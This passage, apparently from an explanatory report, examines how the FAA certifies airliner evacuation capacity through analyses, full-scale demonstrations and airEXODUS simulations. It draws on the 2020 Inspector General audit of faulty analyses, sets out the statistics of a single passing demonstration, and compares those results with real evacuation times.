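But the circular weakens this somewhat by letting the manufacturer use the slowest flow rate or the longest preparation time instead if the standard deviation is large. This option helps most when there are few tests, which is when the manufacturer knows least about how slow the exit could be. With only two tests, the slowest result is always less than one sample standard deviation from the average, whereas with many tests it is usually further away, so using it is no easier.

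The slower rates do not allow for mistakes in dividing people among the doors. A manufacturer could repeat the calculation with 5 or 10 percent more people at each door in turn, but the circular does not call for this. The circular lets the manufacturer choose between the two methods, and an airplane could pass by one and fail by the other, as the second allocation does under these assumptions.

### Averages and the meaning of "conservative"

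The circular describes an analysis as a conservative prediction of what a demonstration would show. The Aviation Consumer Action Project, a passenger group, argued that the 1995 draft contradicted this by allowing average flow rates, which it called "plainly non-conservative". The pilots' association said the draft gave only "lip service" to conservatism.

The working group replied that using averages followed historical precedent and current FAA practice, but that does not make the method conservative. An average is in the middle of the results, so any caution has to come from the time margin or the slower rates. The critics were right about the averages, but whether they were right about the whole method depends on which safeguard the manufacturer uses, because only the slower rates add caution at every door.

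Averages also combine very different people. Galea and colleagues measured how long 2,078 passengers took to get through main-deck Type A doors with assertive crews, including any hesitation. The times ranged from about 0.2 to 4.7 seconds. Most people jumped quickly, but a sizable minority sat down first and took much longer. With about 100 people at a door, many of these differences even out, so the average should be fairly dependable. Differences that affect everyone at a door, such as how assertive the crew is, do not even out. When attendants were less assertive, the fastest passengers were just as fast, but more people were slow. A manufacturer that reuses an interval from a demonstration with a forceful crew is therefore assuming that future crews will be equally forceful.

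### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for the cabin between the seats and the exits. Narrower passageways or a new galley affect the result only if the manufacturer changes the flow rate or the allocation to reflect them. This is why the 747 with four exit pairs and 440 seats had the same calculated evacuation time as the one with five pairs and 550. The simplification is reasonable while people are lined up at every door, but not if a line runs out while others are still on their way.

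Redirecting passengers can cause this. In a demonstration of a wide-body with 255 passengers, Galea and colleagues found that attendants had sent some people from an overwing exit to the front door. The line at the front had already cleared, and nobody went through that door, the last exit to finish, for about three seconds near the end. Three seconds is a third of the required time margin, and a calculation that assumes a continuous line would not predict the gap. A flow rate measured from the first person to the last includes such gaps, but only those in the earlier demonstration, whose cabin and crew may have been different.

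The flight attendants' association made a broader version of this objection in its comments on the 1995 draft. It argued that the management of passenger flow should be "the mortar that binds the evacuation analysis together", and that the draft covered each element in isolation. The working group answered that the manufacturer had to combine all the relevant data into an accurate model of the airplane, and that the FAA would decide whether the model was good enough.

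The final circular does more than that reply suggests, because it requires evidence from a successful demonstration or equivalent test with similar crew duties, cabin layout and allocation. This evidence shows that one crew kept the lines balanced in a similar cabin, but not how likely another crew would be to do the same, or how uneven the lines would be if it did not. Computer simulations can vary the allocation, but the formula assumes a single one.

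Calculations from test data predict the flow of people through an aircraft more reliably than they predict people's decisions. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Aircraft Evacuation Testing* (1993) found that manufacturers' analyses usually matched the observed flow through doors, aisles and slides when test conditions were consistent. It found too little data to predict how people's judgment would vary in changing, hazardous conditions.

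### Chance in a single demonstration

Manufacturers reply that chance also affects the result of a single demonstration. The working group made this argument when a commenter proposed a trial period in which manufacturers would run both an analysis and a demonstration for the same airplane and compare the results. The group said that data from many demonstrations of similar equipment would probably give more confidence than one new demonstration. It cited a passenger in the Boeing 777's demonstration as an example of how much could depend on one person, but did not describe what had happened.

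Galea and colleagues support the statistical part of the argument. If a manufacturer repeated a demonstration many times, the evacuation times would vary, and the one official time could fall anywhere in their range.

The argument is weaker for the allocation of people to doors, because the manufacturer's plan for a new cabin is not an average of repeated trials in that cabin. In the 757 example, the airplane would fail if six more people than planned went to the rear door, even if that door's flow rate were exactly right. A demonstration would test the allocation only once, but with a real crew.

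Chance would still have affected each demonstration in the proposed trial period. Over several airplanes, however, the trial could have shown whether the analyses tended to be too optimistic, and whether the errors came from the flow rates or from the number of people at each door. The working group did not address this use of the comparison in its answer.

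## Checking an analysis and the errors auditors found

A reviewer can check the arithmetic in an evacuation analysis in a few minutes, but checking the data takes longer because it requires the reports of the tests that produced them.

Much of what outsiders know about errors in analyses comes from the Inspector General's 2020 audit, *FAA's Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection*. Two senior members of the House transportation committee had requested it, citing an American Airlines engine fire in Chicago in 2016. The auditors obtained the test data that manufacturers had used for 29 models the FAA had certified by analysis, recalculated the exit times and compared the results. They concluded that the FAA had certified ten models on inaccurate data or had let the manufacturer leave out the times of some passengers and crew.

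The auditors described only a few of these faults and did not name the airplanes or give the size of the errors in seconds. Their examples are still a good guide to what a reviewer should look for.

### Trace each figure to a test

The FAA requires an analysis to be based on test data, so a reviewer should be able to trace every exit preparation time and flow rate to a particular exit in a particular test. A reviewer can't do this with an "industry-accepted average" like those Douglas Aircraft used unless the manufacturer lists the tests used to calculate it.

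A figure can also come from another calculation. In May 2015 the FAA certified a version of the Airbus A320 with more seats. According to the auditors, the approval relied on the A320's 1987 demonstration, a 2012 analysis of the smaller A319, and a partial evacuation test in 2014. But the A319 analysis updated one from 1994, which relied on the A320's 1987 demonstration. Two of the three sources therefore depend at least partly on that demonstration, and a reviewer who treated them as independent would overestimate the strength of the evidence.

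### Reconcile the head counts

The analysis should list the same number of people leaving through each door as the demonstration report, and these numbers should add up to the total aboard, as they do in the A380's published figures.

In one analysis the auditors examined, the counts for three of the four doors differed from those in the demonstration they supposedly came from. The FAA certified the airplane anyway, and the auditors could not tell whether it had noticed the discrepancy.

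A wrong count changes the average interval between people. If 61 people take 60 seconds to pass through a door but the analyst records 66, the interval falls from 1 second to 0.92 seconds, and the predicted time for 90 people at that door drops by almost seven seconds. Recording too few people makes the door look slower than it was.

Checking only the total would miss some mistakes, because five extra people at one door can cancel out five missing at another. A difference can also have a good reason, such as a recount from the video, which the manufacturer should explain in the analysis so that a reviewer can compare both counts.

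### Ask what the manufacturer left out

In a 1996 demonstration, the flight attendants walked through the cabin to check for remaining passengers before leaving, and still got out within 90 seconds. The manufacturer used this demonstration for analyses of two other models, in 1998 and 2011. In both analyses, it excluded the attendants' exit times because the check had made the evacuation longer. The auditors noted that the exclusion produced faster times at the exits the attendants had used. The FAA certified both models.

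The manufacturer had an argument for doing this, since its report on the 1996 test described the check as a "non emergency cabin sweep" that attendants would not perform in an unplanned evacuation. The FAA's guidance also lets manufacturers adjust for unusual events if they document the adjustment.

That could justify removing the seconds spent on the check, but the attendants still have to leave, and the 90-second limit covers the crew. A fairer correction would assume that they left directly behind the last passenger. At a door with an average interval of 0.85 seconds, two attendants would add 1.7 seconds, nearly a fifth of the nine-second margin that the FAA now expects across all exits.

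A reviewer can ask for the result both with and without the excluded times. If the airplane passes either way, the exclusion doesn't affect approval. If it passes only without them, approval depends on whether the reviewer thinks the manufacturer had a good enough reason for leaving them out. The decision may also affect later airplanes, as the second use of the 1996 data shows.

### Ask how old the data are

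The FAA sets no limit on the age of the data, so it could approve a model in 2018 based partly on a 1974 demonstration.

Six of the ten most common US models have approvals based on analysis, and the auditors found that four of those analyses used data at least ten years old.

| Model | Certified | Evidence used | Age at certification (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A321 | 1995 | A320 demonstration, 1987; A321 partial test, 1993 | 8; 2 |
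| Airbus A319 | 1996 | A320 demonstration, 1987 | 9 |
| Boeing 737-700 | 1997 | 737-300 demonstration, 1984; 737-400 demonstration, 1988 | 13; 9 |
| Boeing 737-800 | 1998 | 737-300 demonstration, 1984; 737-400 demonstration, 1988 | 13; 10 |
| Boeing 737-900 | 2001 | 737-300 demonstration, 1984; 737-400 demonstration, 1988 | 16; 13 |
| Airbus A320, more seats | 2015 | A320 demonstration, 1987; A319 analysis, 2012; A320 partial test, 2014 | 28; 3; 1 |

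All six models depend on just three full-scale demonstrations, the latest in 1988. Unusually fast evacuation through one door in one of those demonstrations could therefore affect the approval of several airplanes.

Old data can be valid. If a manufacturer still uses the same door and slide, an inflation time measured in 1987 should apply today. But the people using the equipment have changed more than the equipment has. The average American weighed over 30 pounds more in 2016 than in 1960, and all three demonstrations took place before the FAA changed the required mix of volunteers in 1993.

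It is unclear how much passenger size affects flow rates. In tests in 2004, the FAA found some evidence that a person's girth can affect their ability to evacuate, but did not find that it meaningfully affected how fast people left their seats and reached the aisle. Those tests concerned access to overwing exits, which are usually smaller than the doors at the ends of the cabin. A reviewer might reasonably be most cautious about old flow rates at these exits, where a larger passenger has the least room.

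The age of a test is mainly a reason to ask whether anyone has run a newer one.

### Rerun the calculation with other valid data

For one aircraft model, a manufacturer calculated the evacuation time from data that were about 12 years old, although data about three years old were available. It calculated that everyone assigned to a particular door would get out in less than 90 seconds. When the auditors used the newer data, the calculated time for that door was at least 90 seconds.

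This is the most worrying example in the audit because it changed a pass into a failure. But two tests of the same door can differ by chance, so it does not prove that the older test was wrong or that people had become slower. When the calculated time is close to the limit, a small difference in flow rate can also change the result. In the earlier example based on the Boeing 757, 90 people leave through the front door in 83.5 seconds, at about 71 people a minute. At 65 a minute, they would take more than 90 seconds.

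The auditors described FAA guidance as calling for "the most conservative data collected". If that were the rule, the manufacturer would have had to use the slower test. The FAA's 2012 circular is less strict. It allows averages, but the FAA must agree before a manufacturer omits a relevant, officially witnessed certification test. The auditors did not date the analysis, so it may predate that requirement.

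Suppose the 757's front door had a second valid test, with an average interval of 0.95 seconds compared with 0.847 in the first. The predicted time would be 83.5 seconds with the faster test, 92.7 with the slower one and 88.1 with their average. A reviewer should see all three results. If the manufacturer presents only the first, the reviewer can't tell whether it chose that test for its quality or because it produced a passing result.

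Sending people to other doors might also fix a failure at one door. At the slower rate, moving three people from the front door to the other two would bring every door under 90 seconds, but the time margin would be only 8.3 seconds, short of the nine the FAA expects. The manufacturer would then need to show in some other way that its calculation was conservative, or accept fewer seats.

### Faulty analyses and unsafe airplanes

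The auditors found that ten approvals rested on inaccurate data or incomplete times, but they did not show that any of the ten airplanes is unsafe, or even that any would fail a full-scale demonstration. They checked the paperwork and did not evacuate any of the airplanes. Some errors may have made the predicted time longer, and others may have been smaller than the margin.

Airlines also tend to fly with fewer seats than the approved maximum. The auditors found that in 2017 the average Boeing 737-800 had 166 seats out of a possible 189, and the average A320-200 had 159 out of 190. In the 757 example, 12 percent fewer people at the front door would save about nine seconds, enough to offset many errors of the kind described above.

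The FAA reported to Congress in 2022 that real evacuations had a high level of safety. That is also reassuring, but it does not show whether particular analyses were correct.

A faulty analysis is still unacceptable. The manufacturer has to show that the airplane meets the limit with the maximum number of passengers, and an airline can usually add seats up to that maximum without another certification approval. If the data are wrong, the manufacturer has not properly shown that the airplane complies, although it may well do so.

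The obvious next step is to repeat the calculation with corrected data. If the airplane still passes, the manufacturer can correct its report. If it fails, the FAA can ask for a component test, a full-scale demonstration or a lower seat limit. In their two recommendations, the auditors did not specifically ask the FAA to repeat the calculations for the ten models.

### Who keeps the records

All of these checks require the original test reports. When the auditors asked for these reports, the FAA had to request most of them from the manufacturers. FAA officials said they did not keep details such as which doors passengers chose and whether passengers followed crew instructions, because manufacturers considered the information proprietary. The FAA could still obtain it on request.

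Commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish a report, but the regulator could still keep a copy. Without one, an FAA engineer reviewing a new analysis may have only the manufacturer's summary of a test from decades earlier, and comparing analyses from different manufacturers is even harder.

The agency has made at least one mistake that better records might have prevented. In 2018 it told a passenger group that manufacturers had run full-scale demonstrations with every row of seats 28 inches from the next, citing the Boeing 737-300 and the A320 as examples. The auditors found from the demonstration reports that both airplanes had more space than that. Only one of the 30 reports that mentioned seat spacing described a cabin with 28 inches throughout. The 737-300 and A320 demonstrations are also two of the three that support the six common models in the table above.

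Outside researchers have even less access. *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification* reports that in 1993 manufacturers gave the Office of Technology Assessment too little data to test their models statistically, while the industry was arguing that its mathematical methods were valid.

The 2020 audit omits the names of the ten airplane models and the figures behind the errors, so outsiders cannot repeat the auditors' work or find out whether a particular airplane is among the ten.

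### The FAA's response

The FAA accepted both of the auditors' recommendations but disagreed with much of their reasoning. The audit includes the FAA's full reply, written by Clayton Foushee, the head of the agency's audit office.

Foushee mainly objected that the auditors had overstated the importance of the 90-second demonstration. The FAA takes what it calls a "systems approach", with rules intended to help people survive the accident, give them more time to escape and let them leave as quickly as possible. They cover escape paths, emergency lighting, slides, fire resistance and seat strength. Foushee said the auditors had largely ignored these rules.

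The auditors replied that they had acknowledged improvements in cabin safety, but that only the 90-second standard was meant to show how many passengers could safely evacuate a particular model. The FAA is right that survival depends on much more than the timed test measures, and a fire-resistant cabin does give passengers more time, but such improvements do not correct a wrong passenger count in an analysis.

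Foushee also wrote that the FAA's requirements already consider real conditions such as fire, collapsed landing gear and failed exits. The auditors answered that demonstrations still leave out smoke and passengers using their phones. Foushee objected to the audit's use of evacuation times from real accidents, saying they are unrelated to the certification limit. The auditors said they had included the times to show that the FAA could collect such data.

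Foushee said that the FAA keeps selected data, including test plans, test reports and analyses, and has access to everything else. The auditors found no evidence that the agency used these records to identify risks, or that the records were complete enough to check whether an analysis was accurate.

The last disagreement concerned the FAA's safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks. Foushee acknowledged that the system's requirements do not cover evacuation certification, but said that airlines must identify hazards under it. The auditors said this left unclear how the FAA would collect the data it needed. Airlines also cannot easily find errors in analyses, because manufacturers write the analyses and hold the test reports.

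Foushee did not dispute the finding about the ten models, explain the errors or say whether the FAA would look at those approvals again.

The auditors contacted Airbus, Boeing and the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier, but neither the audit nor Aviation Week's news report on the findings, *FAA To Study Evacuation Data, Protocols*, contains a response from any of them. The manufacturers may have had good explanations for some of the discrepancies, as the note about the cabin sweep suggests, but they do not appear to have given any publicly.

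### The two recommendations by 2026

The auditors recommended that the FAA regularly collect and analyze data on real evacuations to see whether its standards need to change. They also recommended that it keep and analyze critical data from manufacturers' demonstrations and analyses, partly to ensure that future analyses use accurate, up-to-date data. The FAA promised to carry out the second recommendation by March 31, 2021, and the first by the end of that year.

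When the audit came out, the Inspector General listed both recommendations as "resolved but open". A recommendation is resolved once the two agencies agree on what to do, but it stays open until the audited agency has done it and supplied enough evidence. The Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) counted 628 open recommendations across the transportation department on March 31, 2026. It does not list them individually, and neither agency appears to have announced that either evacuation recommendation is closed.

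There are some signs of work on the first. In 2026 the FAA asked passengers to describe evacuations they had been through, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Seeks Passenger Stories From Plane Evacuations*. The committee review that the FAA sent to Congress in 2022 is weaker evidence. The committee had finished its work in May 2020, before the audit was published, and the auditors wanted a regular process rather than a single review.

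The second recommendation matters more for checking analyses, and there is no similar public sign of progress on it. Passengers' accounts may help explain delays in real evacuations, but they cannot show whether a manufacturer copied the right number of people from a demonstration report.

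## Computer simulation of evacuations

The timeline formula treats the people at an exit as a line moving at a steady average rate. A computer simulation instead follows each passenger from seat to exit. Passengers stand up at different moments, walk at different speeds, block one another and sometimes switch exits. The simulation sets some of these details at random, so two runs of the same evacuation give different times. Analysts therefore run it hundreds or thousands of times and report the spread of times.

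The Fire Safety Engineering Group (FSEG) at the University of Greenwich in London developed airEXODUS, one of the few programs built for airliners. *EXODUS* (Galea and Perez Galparsoro, 1993) described an early prototype, and manufacturers have since used the program on designs including the A380.

In an FAA-funded study, *Investigating the Expanded Use of Modelling and Simulation for Evacuation Certifications*, Galea, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) simulated the evacuation of a single-aisle airplane similar to a Boeing 737 or Airbus A320, with 180 passengers and five crew. The airplane has a pair of Type C doors, which are about 30 inches wide, at the front, another pair at the rear, and two pairs of smaller overwing exits.

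### How airEXODUS works

The program covers the cabin floor with a grid of points about half a meter apart. Each point has room for one person. A run then goes through these steps:

1. The program fills the seats with a new set of passengers who match the mix of ages and sexes in Appendix J. It gives each one a walking speed and a response time. A man under 50 takes up to 5 seconds to unfasten his seat belt and stand up, while a woman over 50 takes between 5 and 8.
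2. Each passenger heads for an exit. The analyst decides beforehand whether passengers prefer the nearest exit or the one that would empty the airplane fastest.
3. Passengers move from point to point. At 1.2 meters a second, each move takes about 0.4 seconds. If the next point is occupied, they wait or go around, and if two people want the same point, a rule with a random element decides who gets it. Someone stuck in a long line may try another exit.
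4. The exits open at set times, 8.1 seconds after the start for the doors and 11.6 for the overwing exits. Both figures are averages from past demonstrations.
5. At the exit, each passenger waits for a randomly chosen delay, which covers both hesitating and getting through the opening.

In the 2025 study, a run ended when the last person left the airplane. The measured time therefore excludes the trip down the slide, which would add one or two seconds.

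FSEG measured the exit delays from videos of certification demonstrations. The figures for doors with assertive attendants come from 355 passengers at six doors. The figures for overwing exits come from 417 passengers at 12 exits, with delays of 0.3 to 5.4 seconds per passenger.

The median delay at a door was only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, but in demonstrations about one person a second leaves through a door of this type. Much of the interval comes from people moving up to the door, so the delays alone do not determine the flow rate. FSEG adjusted the grid around the exits several times until the flow rates were within the range seen in demonstrations. The front left door then averaged 60.7 people a minute in the model, compared with 61 in reality. That agreement is a result of the adjustment, so it is little evidence of how well the program predicts.

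The model matched demonstrations less closely at the overwing exits, which averaged about 39.8 people a minute in the model and 34.9 in demonstrations. About 35 people used each of these exits in a typical run, so the model's faster rate would save roughly seven seconds.

The simulated attendants also do not direct anyone. Instead, the analysts assigned the first nine rows to the front door, the last ten to the rear door and the eleven in between to the overwing exits, and used the same plan in all 1,000 runs. Some passengers still changed exits, and between 28 and 41 people used each overwing exit. The simulation therefore shows how evacuations vary under a good plan, but like the timeline formula, it assumes that a crew can carry out the plan.

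### Comparing the program with real demonstrations

The most extensive check is the 2005 report in which Galea and colleagues compared airEXODUS with six past demonstrations, four on wide-body airplanes and two on narrow-bodies. They compared both the total evacuation time and the times at which individual passengers got out. The second comparison is more demanding, because the total can be right by accident if simulated passengers leave too quickly through one exit and too slowly through another. However, the results of all six demonstrations were already available when the comparisons were made.

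Predicting a result in advance is a harder test. FSEG reports that it made a successful "blind" prediction for a Boeing 767. FSEG's slide *Prediction of Certification Trials* gives figures for what is probably the same test. The simulated times ranged from 69.5 to 74.4 seconds and averaged 71.8, while the estimated actual time was 70.3. The average was only 1.5 seconds, or 2.1 percent, too long, which is a good result, although it comes from a single prediction for one airplane.

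In a less reassuring comparison in the 2025 study, FSEG had no video of a demonstration with 185 people, so it used one from June 1988 in which 194 people left a similar airplane in 80.4 seconds. Scaled down to 185 people, that time was about 76.9 seconds. The simulated times ranged from 62.9 to 77.0 seconds, with a median of 67.7.

Galea and colleagues call this a reasonable approximation because the real time of 76.9 seconds is within the simulated range. That is generous, since only two of the 1,000 runs took longer. They note that the real evacuation was less well balanced between exits than most simulated ones, and that a run with a similar imbalance took 75.6 seconds. The real evacuation scored 0.115 on their imbalance scale. But 77 runs scored above 0.1, and only five runs took more than 75 seconds. The fast overwing exits may explain more of the gap than the imbalance does.

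The comparison is probably not independent either. The date matches the Boeing 737-400's demonstration, which also supplied some of the exit delays.

More data from real evacuations would help, but Lovreglio (2026) notes in the lecture slides *validation and verification* that researchers can rarely repeat the same evacuation several times, so they compare a huge number of simulated runs with a few real ones.

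### Other exits, other choices and luggage

Simulation can explore conditions that would be too dangerous or expensive to test with volunteers. In the 2025 study, half the exits were open in every simulation, including two doors and two overwing exits. The study varied only which exits were open and how passengers chose between them.

| Exits in use | Passengers' choice of exit | Median time (s) | 95th percentile (s) | Runs of 90 s or more |
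|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from each pair | Best for the whole airplane | 67.7 | 71.3 | None |
| One from each pair | Nearest | 84.3 | 90.1 | 5.3% |
| Both front doors, two overwing | Best for the whole airplane | 88.6 | 94.7 | 34.8% |
| Both front doors, two overwing | Nearest | 122.0 | 127.7 | All |

The 95th percentile is the time that 95 percent of runs do not exceed.

Evacuating through both front doors is slower than using one door at each end because passengers cannot move up a single aisle fast enough to use two doors at full capacity. One slow passenger in the aisle can also hold up the lines for both doors. When passengers choose the nearest exit, too many use the small overwing exits because most seats are closest to those.

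Making the attendants somewhat less assertive added a second or less to the 95th percentile. FSEG had no data on clearly unassertive attendants at this type of door, so assertiveness may matter more than this result suggests.

An earlier FSEG study for the FAA simulated passengers collecting their luggage. It used the same airplane with both front doors open and passengers heading for the nearest exit. The median time was 120.9 seconds if nobody took a bag, 135.0 if a quarter of passengers did, 167.6 if half did and 198.6 if three-quarters did.

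Galea and colleagues emphasize that 135 seconds is twice the median under certification conditions. But luggage accounts for only 14 of the 67 extra seconds. The rest comes from the less favorable exits and from passengers choosing the nearest one.

Researchers can also combine an evacuation model with a fire model. A 2014 lecture summary from the German university HAW Hamburg describes how Galea's group did this for a fire after a crash. In the simulation, flashover came later, people got out sooner and fewer died with the certification exits open than with another combination.

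### Why orderly demonstrations are not enough

A close match with a demonstration shows that the program can reproduce the behavior of healthy volunteers who can see clearly and mostly follow the attendants' instructions. In an emergency, smoke may hide the exits, people may climb over seats, and an unusual combination of doors may be usable. Simulating these conditions requires different rules and data, and a match with an orderly evacuation provides no evidence that those rules or data are correct.

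For example, Galea and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that their prediction for the case with both front doors open is accurate, because certification demonstrations never use that combination of exits. A narrow aisle very plausibly limits how quickly passengers can reach two doors, but the exact figure of 94.7 seconds is less certain.

The analysts also assumed, based on research into past accidents, that passengers would choose the nearest exit. The program calculated only the consequences of that assumption. The real figure would probably be between the two extremes, since some passengers follow instructions and some do not.

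For other conditions, the data are old or come from outside aviation. The FAA's measurements of how disabled passengers move through a cabin date from the 1970s. For a cabin tilted by collapsed landing gear, modelers would have to use walking speeds from studies of ships and trains.

The 2025 simulations also left out smoke, climbing over seats and families staying together. *Agent-based models of social behaviour and communication in evacuations* (2023), a review of models for many kinds of places, notes that their factors tend to concern individuals, although people often evacuate with relatives or colleagues. A parent who goes back for a child can block an aisle.

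FSEG has also used airEXODUS to reconstruct the 1985 Boeing 737 fire at Manchester Airport, which killed 55 people. A real fire is closer to the conditions that matter, but a reconstruction is weaker evidence than a prediction because modelers who know how an accident ended can adjust uncertain inputs until the result fits.

### New cabin layouts

Simulation is especially attractive for airplanes unlike any that have been in a demonstration, because manufacturers have no data from a similar cabin. FSEG has worked on the design of JetZero's planned blended-wing airliner, whose cabin and wings form a single broad shape.

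*Flying V and Reference Aircraft Evacuation Simulation and Comparison* (2021) uses a simple grid model to compare the Flying V, an airliner with a V-shaped cabin, with the Airbus A350-900. The Flying V had some advantages when everyone left toward the front or everyone left toward the rear, but disadvantages when everyone left on one side. Demonstrations often use the exits on one side, so the current test could make this design look worse than other exit combinations would.

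The researchers call their results preliminary. Simulated passengers might wait in a long line even if a nearby door was free, which could distort a comparison between two cabin shapes.

FSEG considers the successful 767 prediction a compelling argument for using models to certify derivatives of existing airplanes, but says that truly new features also need component tests. That seems right, because a program can calculate how people would move through a new kind of cabin, but someone has to measure how long they hesitate at a new kind of exit.

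### Certifying on a distribution

A regulator could require at least 95 percent of simulated runs to finish within 90 seconds, instead of relying on a single pass-or-fail result. Galea and colleagues propose judging each simulated scenario by its 95th-percentile evacuation time, with at least 1,000 runs per scenario for airEXODUS and a different set of passengers in each run.

The idea comes from shipping. The International Maritime Organization's guidelines for passenger ships call for 500 runs of each of four scenarios, including some in which damage has closed part of the escape route. In every scenario, the 95th percentile evacuation time plus a 25 percent safety allowance must be within the limit of 60 or 80 minutes.

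Requiring 95 percent of simulated runs to take less than 90 seconds would make the outcome depend less on luck than a single test does. In the simulations with both front doors open, about two-thirds of the runs with well-directed passengers met the time limit. An airplane tested once under those conditions would probably pass, but it would clearly fail the 95 percent rule. With one exit from each pair open and passengers choosing the nearest, 94.7 percent of runs were fast enough, which is so close to 95 percent that another 1,000 runs could change the result.

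However, more runs reduce only the effect of chance. If the overwing exits are too fast in the model, they are too fast in all 1,000 runs. The maritime allowance partly protects against such errors, but the proposal for airplanes includes nothing similar. Adding 25 percent to the 71.3 seconds for ordinary certification conditions gives 89.1 seconds, and time on the slide would bring that to about 90, so even the easiest case would be borderline.

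Galea and colleagues do not propose abolishing the live test. Their preferred option combines it with the simulations:

Certification time = *W*₁ × demonstration time + *W*₂ × simulated time

The two weights add up to 1. The simulated time is itself a weighted average of the 95th percentiles for the different scenarios. To pass, an airplane would need both a demonstration time and a certification time below 90 seconds.

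They illustrate this with the four scenarios in the table above and a fifth, in which a quarter of passengers collect luggage and the 95th percentile time is 165.9 seconds. If all five count equally, the simulated time is 109.9 seconds. If the demonstration and the simulations then count equally, the certification time is 93.4 seconds, and the airplane fails. If the scenarios most like a demonstration count for more, the certification time falls to 87.9 seconds, and the airplane passes.

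The regulator would set the weights in advance, so a manufacturer could not choose them to suit its airplane. But a weighted average has the same weakness as the time margin, because a good result can offset a bad one. If the demonstration took 76.9 seconds and had 90 percent of the weight, the airplane could still pass with a simulated time of 207 seconds.

The weights also combine a scenario's importance with confidence in the model. Galea and colleagues call the luggage scenario perhaps the closest to reality, but in their example it gets the smallest weight because its prediction is the least reliable. Uncertainty about a dangerous scenario would therefore make an aircraft easier to certify. Setting a separate time limit for each scenario, with more time for harder conditions, would avoid this.

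Under the proposal, a manufacturer would submit its simulations after the live demonstration, because the regulator would otherwise have to reveal in advance which exits the demonstration will use. Submitting them afterward would lose a good opportunity to test the program with blind predictions. The manufacturer could instead simulate every permitted combination of exits in advance, since an airplane with four exit pairs has only 16.

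### The regulators' position

In 2012 the FAA said it had found no computer program acceptable as a substitute for a full-scale demonstration. The FAA requires test data for an analysis, and simulated times do not count as test data. A simulation built on test data could perhaps support an analysis.

Supporters of simulation have long found this too cautious. In a comment on replacing the single live demonstration with simulation, FlightGlobal asked "why for heaven's sake not?" and cited Galea's argument that simulations can reproduce demonstrations more safely and efficiently.

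The FAA has become more interested in simulation since 2012. It funded the luggage study and the 2025 study. According to the 2025 report, the research could help the agency develop a framework for using analysis directly to certify new products. But the report does not change the rules, and neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have accepted any program as a substitute for a demonstration since 2012.

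Before regulators rely on simulations, Galea and colleagues want them to set simple tests for the software, such as checking that a passenger with a given walking speed takes the right time to cross the cabin. They also recommend a database of past demonstrations that anyone could use to check a program. It would need to show where people sat, which exits they used and when they left. The FAA would first have to get much of this information from the manufacturers.

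## What a pass says about a real emergency

A pass in a full-scale demonstration is a single observation. It is some evidence that the same airplane would pass again with other volunteers and another crew, but much weaker evidence of how an evacuation would go in an accident, where conditions differ.

### The statistics of one trial

Suppose that an airplane would pass a proportion *p* of all the demonstrations its manufacturer could run. The chance that it passes *n* independent demonstrations in a row is *p*ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, a statistician rules out every value of *p* for which such a run of passes would have had less than a 5 percent chance. The lowest value that remains is:

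Lower bound on the pass rate = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Demonstrations, all passed | Lower bound on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

One pass therefore rules out only pass rates below 5 percent. An airplane that would fail nine demonstrations out of ten has a 10 percent chance of passing its only one. To establish a pass rate of 95 percent by the same standard, a manufacturer would need 59 passes and no failures. With 300 people in each demonstration and the FAA's injury rate of 4.6 percent, about 800 people would be hurt.

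The true pass rate may be much higher than this lower bound, and tests of similar doors and slides give reasons to expect that it is. But a pass is slightly less informative when manufacturers can try again after a failure. An airplane with a 50 percent chance of passing each demonstration has a 75 percent chance of passing at least one of two, which is a good reason for the FAA to insist that manufacturers find and correct the cause of a failure before they try again.

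The recorded time adds a lot of information, because an airplane that empties in 78 seconds is more likely to pass again than one that takes 88. How much more likely depends on how widely repeat times would vary, which a single demonstration cannot show. Simulations by Galea and colleagues give a rough estimate. With one exit from each pair open and well-directed passengers, the median time was 67.7 seconds and the 95th percentile was 71.3, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 seconds if the times follow a bell curve. Real repeats with different crews would probably vary more, because the simulated crew followed the same plan every time.

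The next table shows the lowest pass rate consistent with one recorded time at 95 percent confidence, for that standard deviation and a larger one.

| Recorded time (s) | Standard deviation of 2.2 s | Standard deviation of 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | Over 99% | 77% |
| 85 | 73% | 26% |
| 88 | 23% | 11% |

The A380's time of 78 seconds is strong evidence if evacuation times vary little and moderate evidence if they vary more. A time of 88 seconds is not much better than a bare pass either way. Yet the FAA expects a nine-second margin from an analysis, while a demonstration can pass by a tenth of a second.

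All these figures apply to repeats of the same test. Even 59 passes in a dark hangar would not show how quickly people could leave the airplane with smoke filling the cabin or an engine still running.

### How long real evacuations take

Investigators rarely record how long an evacuation took. The Inspector General's report *FAA’s Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection* reviewed 40 US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports on evacuations between 2008 and 2018. Only seven contained a time or enough information to estimate one. The times ranged from 57 seconds to about five minutes.

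Five of the seven events were accidents. The last column below divides the number of people aboard by the evacuation time.

| Flight | Time (min:s) | People aboard | People per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 383 (2016) | 2:11 | 170 | 78 |
| British Airways 2276 (2015) | 2:32 | 170 | 67 |
| Delta 1086 (2015) | 5:00 | 132 | 26 |
| Dynamic International 405 (2015) | 1:48 | 101 | 56 |
| US Airways 1549 (2009) | 3:00 | 155 | 52 |

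All five evacuations took longer than 90 seconds, although none of the airplanes carried an unusually large number of people. In the June 1988 demonstration that Galea and colleagues used for comparison, 194 people got out at an average of 145 a minute. In the Boeing 757's demonstration, about 70 people a minute went through the front door alone, which is faster than people left the whole airplane in four of the five accidents. The auditors did not list how many exits were usable, but door capacity was probably not the main constraint. People must have lost much of the time before they reached a door or while they waited for someone to open one.

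The times are only roughly comparable with a certification result. A demonstration has a fixed start signal, but in an accident the clock might start when the airplane stops, when the captain orders an evacuation or when someone opens the first door. The auditors estimated all the times in the table, except the one for British Airways, from the sequence of events in the investigators' files. They estimated 2 minutes 11 seconds for American 383, while the Flight Safety Foundation gives about 2 minutes 21 seconds.

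Clayton Foushee, who wrote the FAA's reply to the audit, argued that what matters in an emergency is whether people can get out in the time they have. By that standard, an 80-second evacuation can be a disaster, and a five-minute one can be a success if no fire reaches the cabin.

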